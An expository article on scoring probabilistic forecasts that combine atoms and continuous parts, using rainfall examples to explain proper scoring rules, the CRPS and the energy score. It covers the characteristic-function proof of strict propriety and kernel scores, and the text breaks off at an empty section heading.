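# The energy score for forecasts that mix discrete and continuous parts

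## What is a mixed forecast, and why is it hard to score?

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability to every possible outcome. A scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome that occurs into a number, and forecasters can be compared by averaging these numbers over many occasions. The best-known scoring rules suit outcomes that come from a short list (rain or no rain) or vary continuously (tomorrow's temperature). Many quantities combine the two. Rainfall, for example, has some probability of being exactly zero, and the rest of the probability is spread over a continuous range of amounts. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) introduced the energy score, which can grade forecasts of such quantities because it uses only distances. The score is the expected distance between a random draw from the forecast and the outcome, minus half the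 expected distance between two independent draws from the forecast.

Take a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall at one gauge. With probability 0.6 the total is exactly 0 mm. With probability 0.4 it rains, and the amount then follows an exponential distribution with mean 5 mm, so that small amounts are likelier than large ones. The forecast as a whole has a mean of 2 mm and a median of 0 mm, and it puts the chance of more than 5 mm at $0.4e^{-1}$, about 15%. Its cumulative distribution function, the probability of at most $x$ mm, is

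$$F(x) = \begin{cases} 0, & x < 0 \\ 1 - 0.4\,e^{-x/5}, & x \ge 0. \end{cases}$$

The function is 0 for negative amounts, jumps to 0.6 at zero, then rises smoothly towards 1. The height of the jump is the probability of a dry day. A single value with positive probability, like 0 mm here, is called an atom. A mixed forecast is a predictive distribution with at least one atom and a continuous part. Random's *Mixed Distributions*, a chapter of an online probability textbook, allows any countable number of atoms, as long as their total probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

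The rainfall forecast has no ordinary probability density, a function whose area over any range of values equals the probability of that range. For positive amounts, the slope of $F$, which is $0.08\,e^{-x/5}$ per millimetre, serves as a density, but its total area is only 0.4. The remaining probability of 0.6 is all at zero, a single point with no width, so the area above it would be zero whatever the height of the density there. If we instead divide the probability of a small interval around zero by its width, the ratio grows without limit as the interval shrinks. It is about 30 per millimetre when the interval reaches 0.01 mm to either side and about 300 when it reaches 0.001 mm.

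Engineers sometimes write the atom as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike of zero width and area one. This is convenient for calculating probabilities, but *Using the Delta Function*, a section of another online textbook, notes that the delta is not actually a function. It has no finite height at zero to put into a score.

### Where mixed quantities occur

Working rain models have much the same structure as the example. *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (2026) describes a neural network that outputs six numbers for each grid point. One sets the probability that precipitation is exactly zero, and the other five define a mixture of two gamma distributions, one for light rain and one for heavy. *Scalable non-separable spatio-temporal Gaussian process models for large-scale short-term weather prediction* (2026) describes a model that instead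 starts from a hidden, normally distributed variable, replaces every negative value with zero and raises the positive values to a power. The atom at 0 mm therefore holds all the probability that the hidden variable had below zero.

Measurement can create atoms in the same way through censoring, where an observer records a limit in place of any value beyond it. Suppose a laboratory tests devices whose lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with mean 1,000 hours, and stops each test at 2,000 hours. About 13.5% of the devices outlast the test, according to Random, and the laboratory records exactly 2,000 hours for each. An instrument with both a lower and an upper limit produces two atoms, one at each end of its range. *Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data* (2025) gives further examples from ecology and medicine, such as the abundance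 of a species, and criticizes the usual models for allowing an atom only at zero.

Deaths in armed conflict are a more extreme case. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to forecast monthly deaths and reports that 87% of country-months had none. On a grid of cells roughly 55 km across, the share was 99%. Death counts are whole numbers, so their distribution has no continuous part. But the positive counts are so skewed and spread out that the forecaster faces much the same problem. Zero holds most of the probability, and the cases that matter most lie far out in a thin tail. The mean is little help because very different forecasts can share it. A 1% chance of 120 deaths, an example from the paper, has a mean of 1.2, and so does a 60% chance of two deaths.

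Many forecasters issue an ensemble rather than a distribution function. An ensemble is a finite set of sampled values, often from repeated runs of a simulation. Read as a distribution, an ensemble of $N$ values gives probability $1/N$ to each of them (more where values repeat) and none to any other value, so it consists only of atoms, even when the quantity is continuous. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) scores radar-based rain forecasts this way, using ensembles of 20 members. Contestants in the VIEWS challenge could submit between 15 and 1,000 sampled counts for each place and month. One team built its samples in two steps. A classifier estimated the probability of any deaths, which set the share of non-zero samples, and a separate model supplied their sizes. The remaining samples were zeros.

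The same procedure might turn the rainfall forecast into 12 zeros and eight positive amounts. The zeros reproduce a real atom in the forecast, while the eight positive values are atoms only because the sample is finite. Drawing 3.7 mm once doesn't mean that 3.7 mm has a probability of 1/20 and 3.8 mm has none. A score that accepts ensembles must handle both kinds of atom.

### Scoring rules and honesty

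Here, a scoring rule gives the forecast distribution $P$ a penalty $S(P, y)$ when the outcome is $y$, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards in both the 2005 report and the 2007 journal version, so their formulas need a change of sign to be compared with those below. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that most of the more recent literature uses penalties.

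A single outcome proves little about a forecast, so the theory works with averages. Let $S(P, Q)$ be the expected penalty of a forecaster who reports $P$ when the outcome really follows $Q$. A scoring rule is proper if

$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

which means that a forecaster who believes $Q$ can do no better on average than to report $Q$. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$, so that every other report costs something. Both properties are relative to a class of distributions, and a rule that is strictly proper for one class may be undefined outside it.

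The simplest example concerns a yes-or-no event. Let $y$ be 1 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, and let $p$ be the reported probability of rain. The Brier score is $(p - y)^2$. If the true probability is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$\begin{aligned} S(p, q) &= q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 \\ &= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q). \end{aligned}$$

The forecaster controls only the first term of the second line, which is zero exactly when $p = q$. In the rainfall example, $q$ is 0.4. The average penalty is 0.24 for an honest report of 0.4, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.40 for a report of 0 (no chance of rain). On any one dry day, however, the report of 0 does better, with a penalty of 0 against 0.16 for the honest report.

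Every proper scoring rule splits in this way. The expected score of a forecaster who reports the true distribution, $H(Q) = S(Q, Q)$, is the entropy of the score, and for the Brier score it is $q(1-q)$. What a forecaster loses on top of that by reporting $P$ when $Q$ is true is the score divergence,

$$d(P, Q) = S(P, Q) - H(Q),$$

here $(p-q)^2$. The entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and no amount of skill reduces it for a given state of knowledge. For this reason average scores from different places or seasons are poor evidence about who forecasts better. It also explains why quantities that are nearly always zero are awkward to score. Where the true chance of any deaths is 1%, an honest forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.0099, and one who rules deaths out completely has 0.0100.

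Some plausible scoring rules are not proper. If the Brier score used the absolute difference $|p - y|$ instead of the square, the honest report of 0.4 would have an average penalty of 0.48 and a report of 0 only 0.40, so the forecaster would do better to deny any chance of rain. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, gives an example for numerical outcomes, a rule that penalizes vagueness by adding the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. The rainfall distribution has variance 16, so the true forecast has an expected penalty of 16 + 16 = 32 under this rule. A forecast of exactly 2 mm has an expected penalty of only 16, even though that amount has probability zero.

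A score that is proper but not strictly proper is also inadequate for mixed forecasts. The squared error of the forecast mean is proper, but it gives the rainfall forecast the same score as any other distribution with a mean of 2 mm, including one with no dry days. The absolute error of the forecast median is in one way worse. Because the median is 0 mm, a forecaster who predicts a dry day with certainty gets the same score as one who reports the true distribution, and the wet part of the forecast has no effect on the score.

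Ranking forecasters by their average score under a strictly proper rule also tends to favour those who know more, as well as those who report honestly, at least among forecasters who use their information well. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) cites the result that a forecaster who has additional information, and uses it optimally, gets a better expected score than one who makes optimal use of less. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores may rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

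### What a score for mixed forecasts should do

The first requirement is that the score accept any distribution, with or without a density. The logarithmic score, probably the most widely used rule in statistics because minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood, does not meet it as it stands. For a forecast with density $f$ it is

$$\mathrm{LogS}(f, y) = -\log f(y),$$

and on a dry day the rainfall forecast has no $f(0)$ to insert. For outcomes from a list, the probability of the outcome takes the place of the density, and the score works well. A mixed forecast needs some of each.

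If forecasters approximate their atoms by narrow densities, the score no longer meets the second requirement, that it reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster spreads the 0.6 evenly over an interval of width $w$ around zero. The density there is then at least $0.6/w$, so the penalty on a dry day falls without limit as $w$ shrinks. The forecaster gains by making the spike ever narrower and can neglect the rest of the distribution. *Probabilistic supervised learning* (Gressmann, Király and colleagues, 2018) describes the same failure in machine learning. If exact values recur in the data, a model can place an arbitrarily high density on a value it has already seen and gain when that value recurs.

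The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, starts from the cumulative distribution function, which every distribution on the real line has:

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2 \, dx.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}$ is 0 when $x$ is below the outcome $y$ and 1 otherwise. At each threshold $x$, the integrand is the Brier score for the event "at most $x$ mm", and the CRPS adds up these scores over all thresholds. A jump in $F$ causes no difficulty. Lindgren shows that the algebra for the Brier score carries over at each threshold, giving a divergence of $\int (F-G)^2\,dx$ and an entropy of $\int G(1-G)\,dx$ when the true distribution function is $G$. For the rainfall forecast, the entropy is 1.6 mm, which is the average penalty for a forecaster who has the distribution exactly right.

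The third requirement is that scores stay comparable between forecasters who put their atoms in different places. Suppose the day is dry. One forecaster has an atom at 0 mm, a second groups dry days with drizzle and has an atom at 0.1 mm, and a third has submitted 20 sampled amounts. Measuring densities against a mixture of length and counting measures repairs the logarithmic score, but then everybody must agree beforehand on which values may be atoms. Gneiting and Raftery mention this repair for rainfall but find it "more compelling" to work from distribution functions directly.

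Scores that depend only on the probability or density assigned to the outcome also give no credit for near misses. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, gives an example with three ordered categories. When the third occurs, a forecaster who was certain of the second gets the same Brier and logarithmic scores as one who was certain of the first. The effect is worse with atoms, because on a dry day a forecaster who put all probability on 0.1 mm of rain gets the same score as one who put it all on 100 mm. The CRPS of a single-atom forecast is the absolute error, so these two forecasters would receive scores of 0.1 mm and 100 mm.

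Gressmann and colleagues wanted a strictly proper score for mixed distributions that was also simple to compute, and judged that a good solution "appears to be an open question". They list several drawbacks of CRPS-type scores, including that they apply only to a single real-valued quantity and generally require numerical integration. The energy score can handle several quantities at once because it uses distances, which can be defined in any number of dimensions. For an ensemble, its expectations are finite sums, so no numerical integration is needed.

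## How is the energy score built from energy distance, and why does it reward honesty?

Take two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, and make two independent draws from each: $X$ and $X'$ from $P$, $Y$ and $Y'$ from $Q$. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, a draw from one is on average as far from a draw from the other as two draws from a single distribution are from each other. If they differ, the distances between them are larger on average than the distances within them. The squared energy distance measures the excess:

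$$D^2_\beta(P,Q) = 2\,E\|X-Y\|^\beta - E\|X-X'\|^\beta - E\|Y-Y'\|^\beta.$$

Here $\|x-y\|$ is the straight-line distance in any number of dimensions, which for a single quantity is $|x-y|$. The exponent $\beta$ lies strictly between 0 and 2 and is usually 1. The expectations must be finite, so forecasts with very heavy tails may need a smaller $\beta$.

An outcome $y$ is a single value, but it can stand in for $Q$ as the distribution that gives probability 1 to $y$. Then $Y$ and $Y'$ both equal $y$ and the last term is zero. Half of what remains is the energy score:

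$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(P,y) = E\|X-y\|^\beta - \tfrac12\,E\|X-X'\|^\beta.$$

For the rainfall forecast with $\beta = 1$, the expected distance from a draw to the outcome is $y - 2 + 4e^{-y/5}$ mm, and the expected distance between two draws is 3.2 mm. On a dry day the score is 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 mm. If 10 mm falls, the score is 8.54 − 1.6 = 6.94 mm.

### What the two terms do

The first term penalises a forecast for putting probability far from the outcome. On its own it would be a bad scoring rule. Its expected value is the expected distance from $x$ to the outcome, averaged over draws $x$ from the forecast, so a forecaster minimises it by putting all the probability on the $x$ with the smallest expected distance. With $\beta = 1$ and one quantity, that $x$ is the median, here 0 mm. Forecasting a dry day with certainty would give an expected penalty of 2 mm, while reporting the true distribution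 would give 3.2 mm.

With squared distances, the mean is the best single value. Gneiting and Raftery find this flaw in the "predictive model choice criterion", which measures model fit using the same formula as Lindgren's example of an improper rule.

The second term lowers the penalty more when the forecast is more spread out, and it does not depend on the outcome. It reduces the honest forecaster's expected penalty from 3.2 to 1.6 mm. The forecaster who is certain of a dry day gets no reduction, because that forecast has no spread, and the expected penalty stays at 2 mm.

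The credit has to be exactly one half of the expected distance between draws. Suppose a forecaster has the exponential distribution of wet-day amounts right and chooses only the probability of rain, $p$, when the true probability is $q$. Two draws are on average 5 mm apart unless both are dry, whether one of them is wet or both are. So

$$E|X-Y| = 5\,[1-(1-p)(1-q)], \qquad E|X-X'| = 5\,[1-(1-p)^2].$$

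If the credit were $c$ times the second quantity, the expected penalty would be lowest where $1-p = (1-q)/(2c)$, or at $p = 0$ if that equation has no solution between 0 and 1. When $q = 0.4$ and $c = \tfrac12$, the best report is also 0.4. With $c = 1$, the best report would be 0.7, which exaggerates the chance of rain. With $c = \tfrac14$, it would be 0.

### The cost of a wrong forecast

The same cancellation works for any pair of distributions. If the forecaster reports $P$ and the outcome follows $Q$, averaging the score over outcomes gives

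$$S(P,Q) = E\|X-Y\|^\beta - \tfrac12 E\|X-X'\|^\beta.$$

For an honest report, $X$ and $X'$ have the distribution $Q$ as well. Both expectations are then equal to $E\|Y-Y'\|^\beta$, and the entropy of the score is

$$H(Q) = S(Q,Q) = \tfrac12 E\|Y-Y'\|^\beta.$$

Subtracting the entropy from the expected score gives the score divergence:

$$\begin{aligned} d(P,Q) &= E\|X-Y\|^\beta - \tfrac12 E\|X-X'\|^\beta - \tfrac12 E\|Y-Y'\|^\beta \\ &= \tfrac12\,D^2_\beta(P,Q). \end{aligned}$$

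A forecaster who reports $P$ instead of $Q$ loses, on average, half the squared energy distance between them. If only the probability of rain is wrong, the loss is $2.5\,(p-q)^2$ mm, which is 2.5 mm times the divergence of the Brier score. For a forecaster who reports 0.5 instead of 0.4, the average loss is 0.025 mm.

Sources define "energy distance" differently. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Energy statistics*, use the name for the quantity called the squared energy distance here, and other authors use it for the square root of that quantity. *Distributional Diffusion Models with Scoring Rules* (2025) uses it for the score divergence, which is half the squared energy distance. The "energy distance" between the rainfall forecast and a forecast that gives a dry day probability 1 is therefore 0.8 mm, 0.89 (in square roots of millimetres) or 0.4 mm under these three definitions, respectively.

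### Why honesty is the only best report

The energy score is proper if $D^2_\beta(P,Q)$ is never negative, and strictly proper if it is zero only when $P = Q$. Neither fact is obvious from the definition, which subtracts two positive terms from a third. The usual proof rewrites the three expectations as an integral of a square, using characteristic functions. The characteristic function of $P$ is

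$$\varphi_P(t) = E\,e^{i\langle t, X\rangle},$$

where $\langle t, X\rangle$ is the inner product, or simply $tX$ for a single quantity. It describes the distribution by its frequencies, much as a spectrum describes a sound. Every distribution has a characteristic function, and no two distributions share one. Székely and Rizzo prove that in $m$ dimensions, for $0 < \beta < 2$ and with finite expectations,

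$$D^2_\beta(P,Q) = \frac{1}{C}\int \frac{|\varphi_P(t)-\varphi_Q(t)|^2}{\|t\|^{m+\beta}}\,dt, \qquad C = \frac{2\pi^{m/2}\,\Gamma(1-\beta/2)}{\beta\,2^\beta\,\Gamma\!\big(\tfrac{m+\beta}{2}\big)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers.

The proof begins with a formula for a single distance:

$$\int \frac{1-\cos\langle t,x\rangle}{\|t\|^{m+\beta}}\,dt = C\,\|x\|^\beta.$$

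Substituting $s = \|x\|\,t$ takes a factor of $\|x\|^\beta$ out of the integral. The remaining integral is a constant, because the weight depends only on the length of $t$ and so the direction of $x$ doesn't matter. The limits on $\beta$ come from requiring this constant to be finite. Near $t = 0$ the numerator shrinks like $\|t\|^2$, so the integral converges there only if $\beta < 2$. For large $t$ the numerator never exceeds 2, and the integral converges there only if $\beta > 0$.

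Next, multiplying out the square and taking expectations over independent draws gives

$$\begin{aligned} |\varphi_P(t)-\varphi_Q(t)|^2 = {} & 2E[1-\cos\langle t,X-Y\rangle] \\ & - E[1-\cos\langle t,X-X'\rangle] - E[1-\cos\langle t,Y-Y'\rangle]. \end{aligned}$$

Dividing by $\|t\|^{m+\beta}$ and integrating turns each term on the right into $C$ times an expected distance, and together they make $C\,D^2_\beta(P,Q)$.

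The integrand is a square divided by a positive number, so the integral cannot be negative, and the score is proper. If the integral is zero, the two characteristic functions agree except perhaps on a set of frequencies with zero volume. Characteristic functions are continuous, so they then agree everywhere. The integral is therefore zero only when $P = Q$, which makes the score strictly proper.

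We can check this with the rainfall forecast. Its characteristic function is $0.6 + 0.4/(1-5it)$, and that of a day that is certain to be dry is 1. The squared absolute difference is $4t^2/(1+25t^2)$. Dividing by $t^2$ and integrating gives $4\pi/5$. Dividing this by $C$, which is $\pi$ when $m = \beta = 1$, gives a squared energy distance of 0.8 mm, as before.

The proof doesn't use a density, so it applies unchanged to mixed forecasts and ensembles, and forecasters need not agree on where atoms may lie. The atom at 0 mm, for example, adds the constant 0.6 to the characteristic function. The exponent $\beta$ affects only the weight on each frequency. A smaller $\beta$ puts relatively more weight on high frequencies, and therefore on fine detail such as the difference between an atom and a narrow spike.

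### Why the exponent must be less than 2

At $\beta = 2$ the expectations are easy to calculate. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the forecast and $V$ its variance (summed over the components if there are several). Then $E\|X-y\|^2 = \|\mu-y\|^2 + V$ and $\tfrac12E\|X-X'\|^2 = V$, so

$$\mathrm{ES}_2(P,y) = \|\mu-y\|^2.$$

The credit for spread completely cancels the penalty for spread, leaving only the squared error of the mean, which is proper but not strictly proper.

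A $\beta$ slightly below 2 satisfies the theorem but has nearly the same weakness. The table below shows an honest forecaster's expected score in the rainfall example and the additional expected loss for a forecaster who reports exactly 2 mm.

| $\beta$ | Honest report | Extra cost of reporting exactly 2 mm | Extra cost as a share of the honest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.08 | 68% |
| 1.5 | 4.76 | 1.09 | 23% |
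| 1.9 | 12.45 | 0.41 | 3% |
| 2 | 16 | 0 | 0% |

Each row has its own unit, millimetres to the power $\beta$, so only the last column allows comparison between rows.

The score is not proper when $\beta > 2$. Suppose the true distribution gives probability one half each to 0 mm and 2 mm, and a forecaster reports exactly 1 mm. The forecast is always 1 mm from the outcome, and two independent draws from the true distribution are 2 mm apart half of the time. The squared energy distance is therefore $2 - 2^{\beta-1}$, which is positive for $\beta < 2$, zero at $\beta = 2$ and negative for $\beta > 2$. At $\beta = 4$, the expected penalty is 1 for the dishonest report and 4 for the honest one.

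### The Hilbert-space picture

The calculation for $\beta = 2$ also explains geometrically why smaller exponents work. Imagine assigning a vector $\psi_x$ to every possible value $x$, in such a way that

$$\|\psi_x-\psi_{x'}\|^2 = \|x-x'\|^\beta.$$

Isaac Schoenberg showed in the 1930s that such vectors exist for $0 < \beta < 2$. They may need infinitely many dimensions, but lengths and angles still behave as in ordinary geometry. Such a space is called a Hilbert space.

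For the values 0, 1 and 2 mm, the vectors form a triangle whose sides have squared lengths 1, 1 and $2^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the triangle is right-angled, with corners at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The forecast that gives equal probability to 0 and 2 mm corresponds to the average of their two vectors, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, and a forecast of exactly 1 mm corresponds to $(1,0)$. The score divergence is the squared distance between these points, which is one half. With $\beta = 2$ the triangle flattens into a line and the average falls exactly on the vector for 1 mm, so the score does not distinguish the two forecasts. With $\beta > 2$ the longest side would be longer than the other two combined, so no such triangle exists.

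In general, a distribution $P$ corresponds to the average vector $m_P = E\,\psi_X$. Repeating the algebra for $\beta = 2$ with these vectors gives

$$\mathrm{ES}_\beta(P,y) = \|m_P-\psi_y\|^2, \qquad d(P,Q) = \|m_P-m_Q\|^2.$$

So the energy score is still the squared error of a mean. But for $\beta < 2$, different distributions have different mean vectors, so an error in any part of the distribution moves the vector away from its correct position.

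The same construction works with other functions $h(x,x')$ in place of distance, and the result is called a kernel score:

$$S(P,y) = E\,h(X,y) - \tfrac12 E\,h(X,X').$$

According to *Energy-Tweedie* (2025), the score is proper exactly when $h$ is conditionally negative definite. This means that $h$ is symmetric and

$$\sum_{i,j} a_i a_j\,h(x_i,x_j) \le 0$$

for any finite set of points and any weights $a_i$ that add up to zero. The condition is less strange than it looks. If two forecasts give probabilities $p_i$ and $q_i$ to the points $x_i$, the differences $a_i = p_i - q_i$ add up to zero, and the score divergence is minus one half of the sum. The condition therefore says that no report does better on average than the truth.

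Strict propriety also requires the squared energy distance, with $h$ in place of distance, to be positive for every pair of different distributions, including continuous and mixed ones. Checking finite sets of points is not enough. A kernel score that used only frequencies up to some limit could distinguish any two distributions on finitely many points, but would give equal expected scores to two different distributions whose characteristic functions agree up to that limit.

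The choice of distance also affects whether the score is strictly proper. Suppose a forecast covers two rain gauges and the score adds the absolute differences at each gauge instead of using straight-line distance. With $\beta = 1$, the score is the sum of two one-gauge scores, so it doesn't depend on whether the forecast tends to have both gauges wet on the same days. It is therefore proper but not strictly proper. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a family of scores based on other distances as strictly proper, but they include this case at the edge of the family, and it should be left out.

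*Efficient pooling of predictions via kernel embeddings* (2024) lists the CRPS and the Brier score among the kernel scores. The logarithmic score is not a kernel score. The CRPS is the energy score for one quantity with $\beta = 1$. When the outcome is 0 or 1, every distance is also 0 or 1, so the energy score equals the Brier score for any $\beta$.

Kernel scores also have a symmetric divergence, so a forecaster loses as much on average by reporting $P$ when $Q$ is true as by reporting $Q$ when $P$ is true. For example, a forecaster who is certain of a dry day when the rainfall distribution is true loses 0.4 mm on average, and so does one who reports the rainfall distribution when the day is certain to be dry. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, under mild conditions, kernel scores are essentially the only proper scores with this property. One condition is that forecasters may put all probability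 on one value, which an atom-friendly score must allow.

### What singles out the energy score

Many functions are conditionally negative definite, so there are many kernel scores. Waghmare and Ziegel show that, up to a constant factor, the energy scores are the only ones that meet three requirements. The score must not change when the forecast and the outcome are shifted together, or when they are rotated together. And when all values are multiplied by a positive number $c$, the score must be multiplied by a fixed power of $c$.

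This follows from the characteristic-function form. If a kernel score is invariant under shifts, its divergence is a weighted integral of $|\varphi_P-\varphi_Q|^2$, possibly plus a term that depends only on the difference in means. If the score is also invariant under rotations, the weight depends only on the length of $t$. The scaling requirement then forces the weight to be a power of that length, and the integral converges only when the exponent is $-(m+\beta)$ with $0<\beta<2$. The term in the means scales with the square of the units, so it can appear only at $\beta = 2$, where it is the whole score. Székely and Rizzo had already given a version of this argument for $\beta = 1$, but only for distances that are weighted integrals with a continuous, positive weight.

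The scaling requirement has a practical side. Consider the kernel score with $h(x,x') = 1 - e^{-(x-x')^2}$, and two forecasters who issue single values on two days. One has errors of 0 and 10 mm, the other an error of 4 mm on both days. In millimetres, the first forecaster has a total penalty of about 1 and the second about 2. If both convert their figures to metres and the formula stays the same, the totals are about 0.00010 and 0.00003, and the ranking is reversed. The energy score with $\beta = 1$ gives 10 and 8 mm, and the second forecaster wins in any unit. (A user of the other kernel can avoid the problem by rescaling its width along with the data, but must first choose a width.)

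The theorem compares the energy score only with other kernel scores. The logarithmic score is not a kernel score, and a change of units also preserves its rankings, because it adds the same amount to every forecaster's penalty for a given outcome. It is also not obvious that a score for rainfall should be invariant under shifts, since a user may care much more about the difference between 0 and 1 mm than about the difference between 50 and 51 mm. The theorem does not determine $\beta$ either, although $\beta = 1$ has the advantage that the score is in the same units as the data.

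### Where the score came from

The Hungarian mathematician Gábor Székely introduced energy statistics in lectures in the mid-1980s. The name comes from Newton's gravitational potential energy, which depends on the distance between two bodies. The analogy is loose because gravitational potential varies with the inverse of distance, while energy statistics use positive powers. Székely and Rizzo point out that positive powers also occur in physics, since the energy of a stretched spring grows with the square of the distance it is stretched.

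Székely's 1989 lecture notes contained the proof for a single quantity. A special case, that $E|X+X'| \ge E|X-X'|$ for any two independent draws from the same distribution, was a problem in a 1990 Hungarian university mathematics contest. It follows from comparing the distribution of $X$ with that of $-X$. Part of the mathematics is older, as Gel'fand and Shilov had worked out the Fourier transforms of powers of distance in a book whose English translation appeared in 1964. Russian, German and Austrian mathematicians proved related results, and Székely and Rizzo say the inequality had become "international folklore".

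These early uses compared samples rather than scoring forecasts. Baringhaus and Franz (2004), in *On a new multivariate two-sample test*, tested whether two samples come from the same distribution by taking the distances between the samples and subtracting half of the distances within each. Gneiting and Raftery cite a lemma from that paper for the formula that expresses the CRPS in terms of expected distances. They cite a 2003 technical report by Székely for the strict propriety of the energy score, and add their own, more general argument based on negative definite functions.

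Energy distance, which compares two samples, became a way to score forecasts when one sample was replaced by a single outcome. In September 2004, Gneiting told a workshop on forecast verification that the CRPS belonged to a new and much broader class, the energy scores (*Assessing Probabilistic Forecasts of Continuous Weather Variables*). The slides explicitly included quantities that are partly discrete and partly continuous. The first version of Gneiting and Raftery's report has the same date, and the journal version followed in 2007.

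## What does the score do at an atom?

Splitting a forecast into its atom and its continuous part shows what each contributes to the energy score. Suppose the forecast gives probability $p$ to a value $a$ and otherwise follows a continuous distribution $F$, and let $X$ and $X'$ be independent draws from $F$ alone. With $\beta = 1$, the expected distance from the forecast to the outcome is $p|a-y| + (1-p)E|X-y|$. Two draws from the whole forecast both equal $a$ with probability $p^2$, and the distance between them is then zero. Exactly one of them equals $a$ with probability $2p(1-p)$, and neither does with probability $(1-p)^2$. Subtracting half the expected distance between the two draws gives

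$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{ES}(P,y) = {} & p|a-y| + (1-p)E|X-y| \\ & - p(1-p)E|X-a| - \tfrac12(1-p)^2E|X-X'|.\end{aligned}$$

In the rainfall example, $E|X-a|$ and $E|X-X'|$ are both 5 mm, and $E|X-y| = y-5+10e^{-y/5}$. The formula then gives the same score as before:

$$\mathrm{ES}(P,y) = y + 4e^{-y/5} - 3.6 \quad \text{for } y \ge 0.$$

*Evaluating Probabilistic Forecasts with scoringRules* (Jordan, Krüger and Lerch, 2017) gives a closed form for the CRPS of an exponential distribution with an atom at its lower end. With an atom of 0.6 and a scale of 5 mm, the formula reduces to the same expression. The accompanying R package computes this CRPS directly, but its manual, *Scoring Rules for Parametric and Simulated Distribution Forecasts* (Jordan, Krueger and colleagues, 2024), lists no logarithmic score for this family.

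| Rainfall | Score of the mixed forecast (mm) | Score of a forecast certain of a dry day (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 0.40 | 0 |
| 0.1 mm | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| 1 mm | 0.67 | 1 |
| 5 mm | 2.87 | 5 |
| 10 mm | 6.94 | 10 |
| Average, if the mixed forecast is true | 1.60 | 2 |

The CRPS integral gives the same value at 5 mm. Thresholds below the outcome contribute $\int_0^5 (1-0.4e^{-x/5})^2\,dx = 2.82$, and thresholds above it contribute $\int_5^\infty (0.4e^{-x/5})^2\,dx = 0.05$, for a total of 2.87 mm.

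The forecast that is certain of a dry day scores better than the mixed forecast when less than about 0.5 mm falls, and worse when more falls. The honest forecaster's average score is 0.4 mm on a dry day and 3.4 mm on a wet one, so dry days account for only 15% of the expected penalty, although 60% of days are dry.

The score is continuous at the atom but has a kink there. At an outcome $y$, the slope of the score is twice the forecast probability of an outcome of at most $y$, minus 1. At 0 mm the slope rises from −1 to 0.2, an increase of $2p$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of exactly 0 mm. Because the slope always lies between −1 and 1, the score never changes by more than the outcome does.

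### The cost of a wrong atom probability

Suppose a forecaster has $a$ and $F$ right but reports $p$ when the true probability of the atom is $q$. In the Hilbert-space picture, all such forecasts lie on a straight line between the vector for the atom and the mean vector of $F$. Changing the probability from $q$ to $p$ moves the forecast by a fraction $|p-q|$ of the distance between them. The score divergence is the square of the distance moved:

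$$d(P,Q) = (p-q)^2\,\big(E|X-a| - \tfrac12E|X-X'|\big).$$

The factor in brackets is the score divergence between a forecast that puts all its probability on $a$ and $F$. For the rainfall forecast it is the 2.5 mm found earlier, so a forecaster who reports a 0.4 chance of a dry day when the true chance is 0.6 loses 0.04 × 2.5 = 0.1 mm on average. The factor weights the Brier divergence and depends on how far the atom is from the rest of the distribution.

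If wet days had a mean of 50 mm instead of 5 mm, the weight would be 25 mm and the same error would worsen the score by 1 mm. So in an average over many gauges, errors in the probability of a dry day have the most effect at gauges where wet days bring the most rain.

An atom in the middle of the continuous part has less weight than one at the edge. Suppose a price is often unchanged from one day to the next, and the other changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation 5. The weight is then about 1.2, less than half the weight for the exponential distribution, which has the same standard deviation.

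All kernel scores, including the energy score, penalize the squared difference in the atom's probability, and they differ only in the weight. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by Savage that any symmetric score divergence must be proportional to $(p-q)^2$ for forecasts over the same two events. The result applies here because the forecasts differ only in how they divide probability between two fixed components. Since the difference is squared, omitting a rare atom adds very little to the energy score. If an atom at 0 mm had a true probability of 1% and a forecaster left it out, the average loss would be 0.00025 mm, whereas the logarithmic score can give an infinite loss for the same omission.

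Even a large error in the probability can take months of daily forecasts to detect. A forecast of 0.4 scores 0.5 mm worse than a forecast of 0.6 on dry days, but it scores better on days with more than 1.4 mm of rain. The daily difference in score has a mean of 0.1 mm and a standard deviation of about 0.61 mm. If days are independent, it takes about 150 of them for the expected average difference to reach twice its standard error.

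When a forecast has several atoms, the distances between them also matter. For forecasts on a finite set of values, *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models* (2026) writes the squared energy distance as a sum over pairs of values, weighting each distance by the errors in the two values' probabilities. If a forecaster wrongly moves probability $\varepsilon$ from one value to another, only two of these errors are non-zero, and the average loss is $\varepsilon^2$ times the distance between the two values raised to the power $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, moving 0.2 from 0 mm to 0.1 mm gives an average loss of 0.004 mm, and moving it to 10 mm gives 0.4 mm.

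### An atom against a narrow peak

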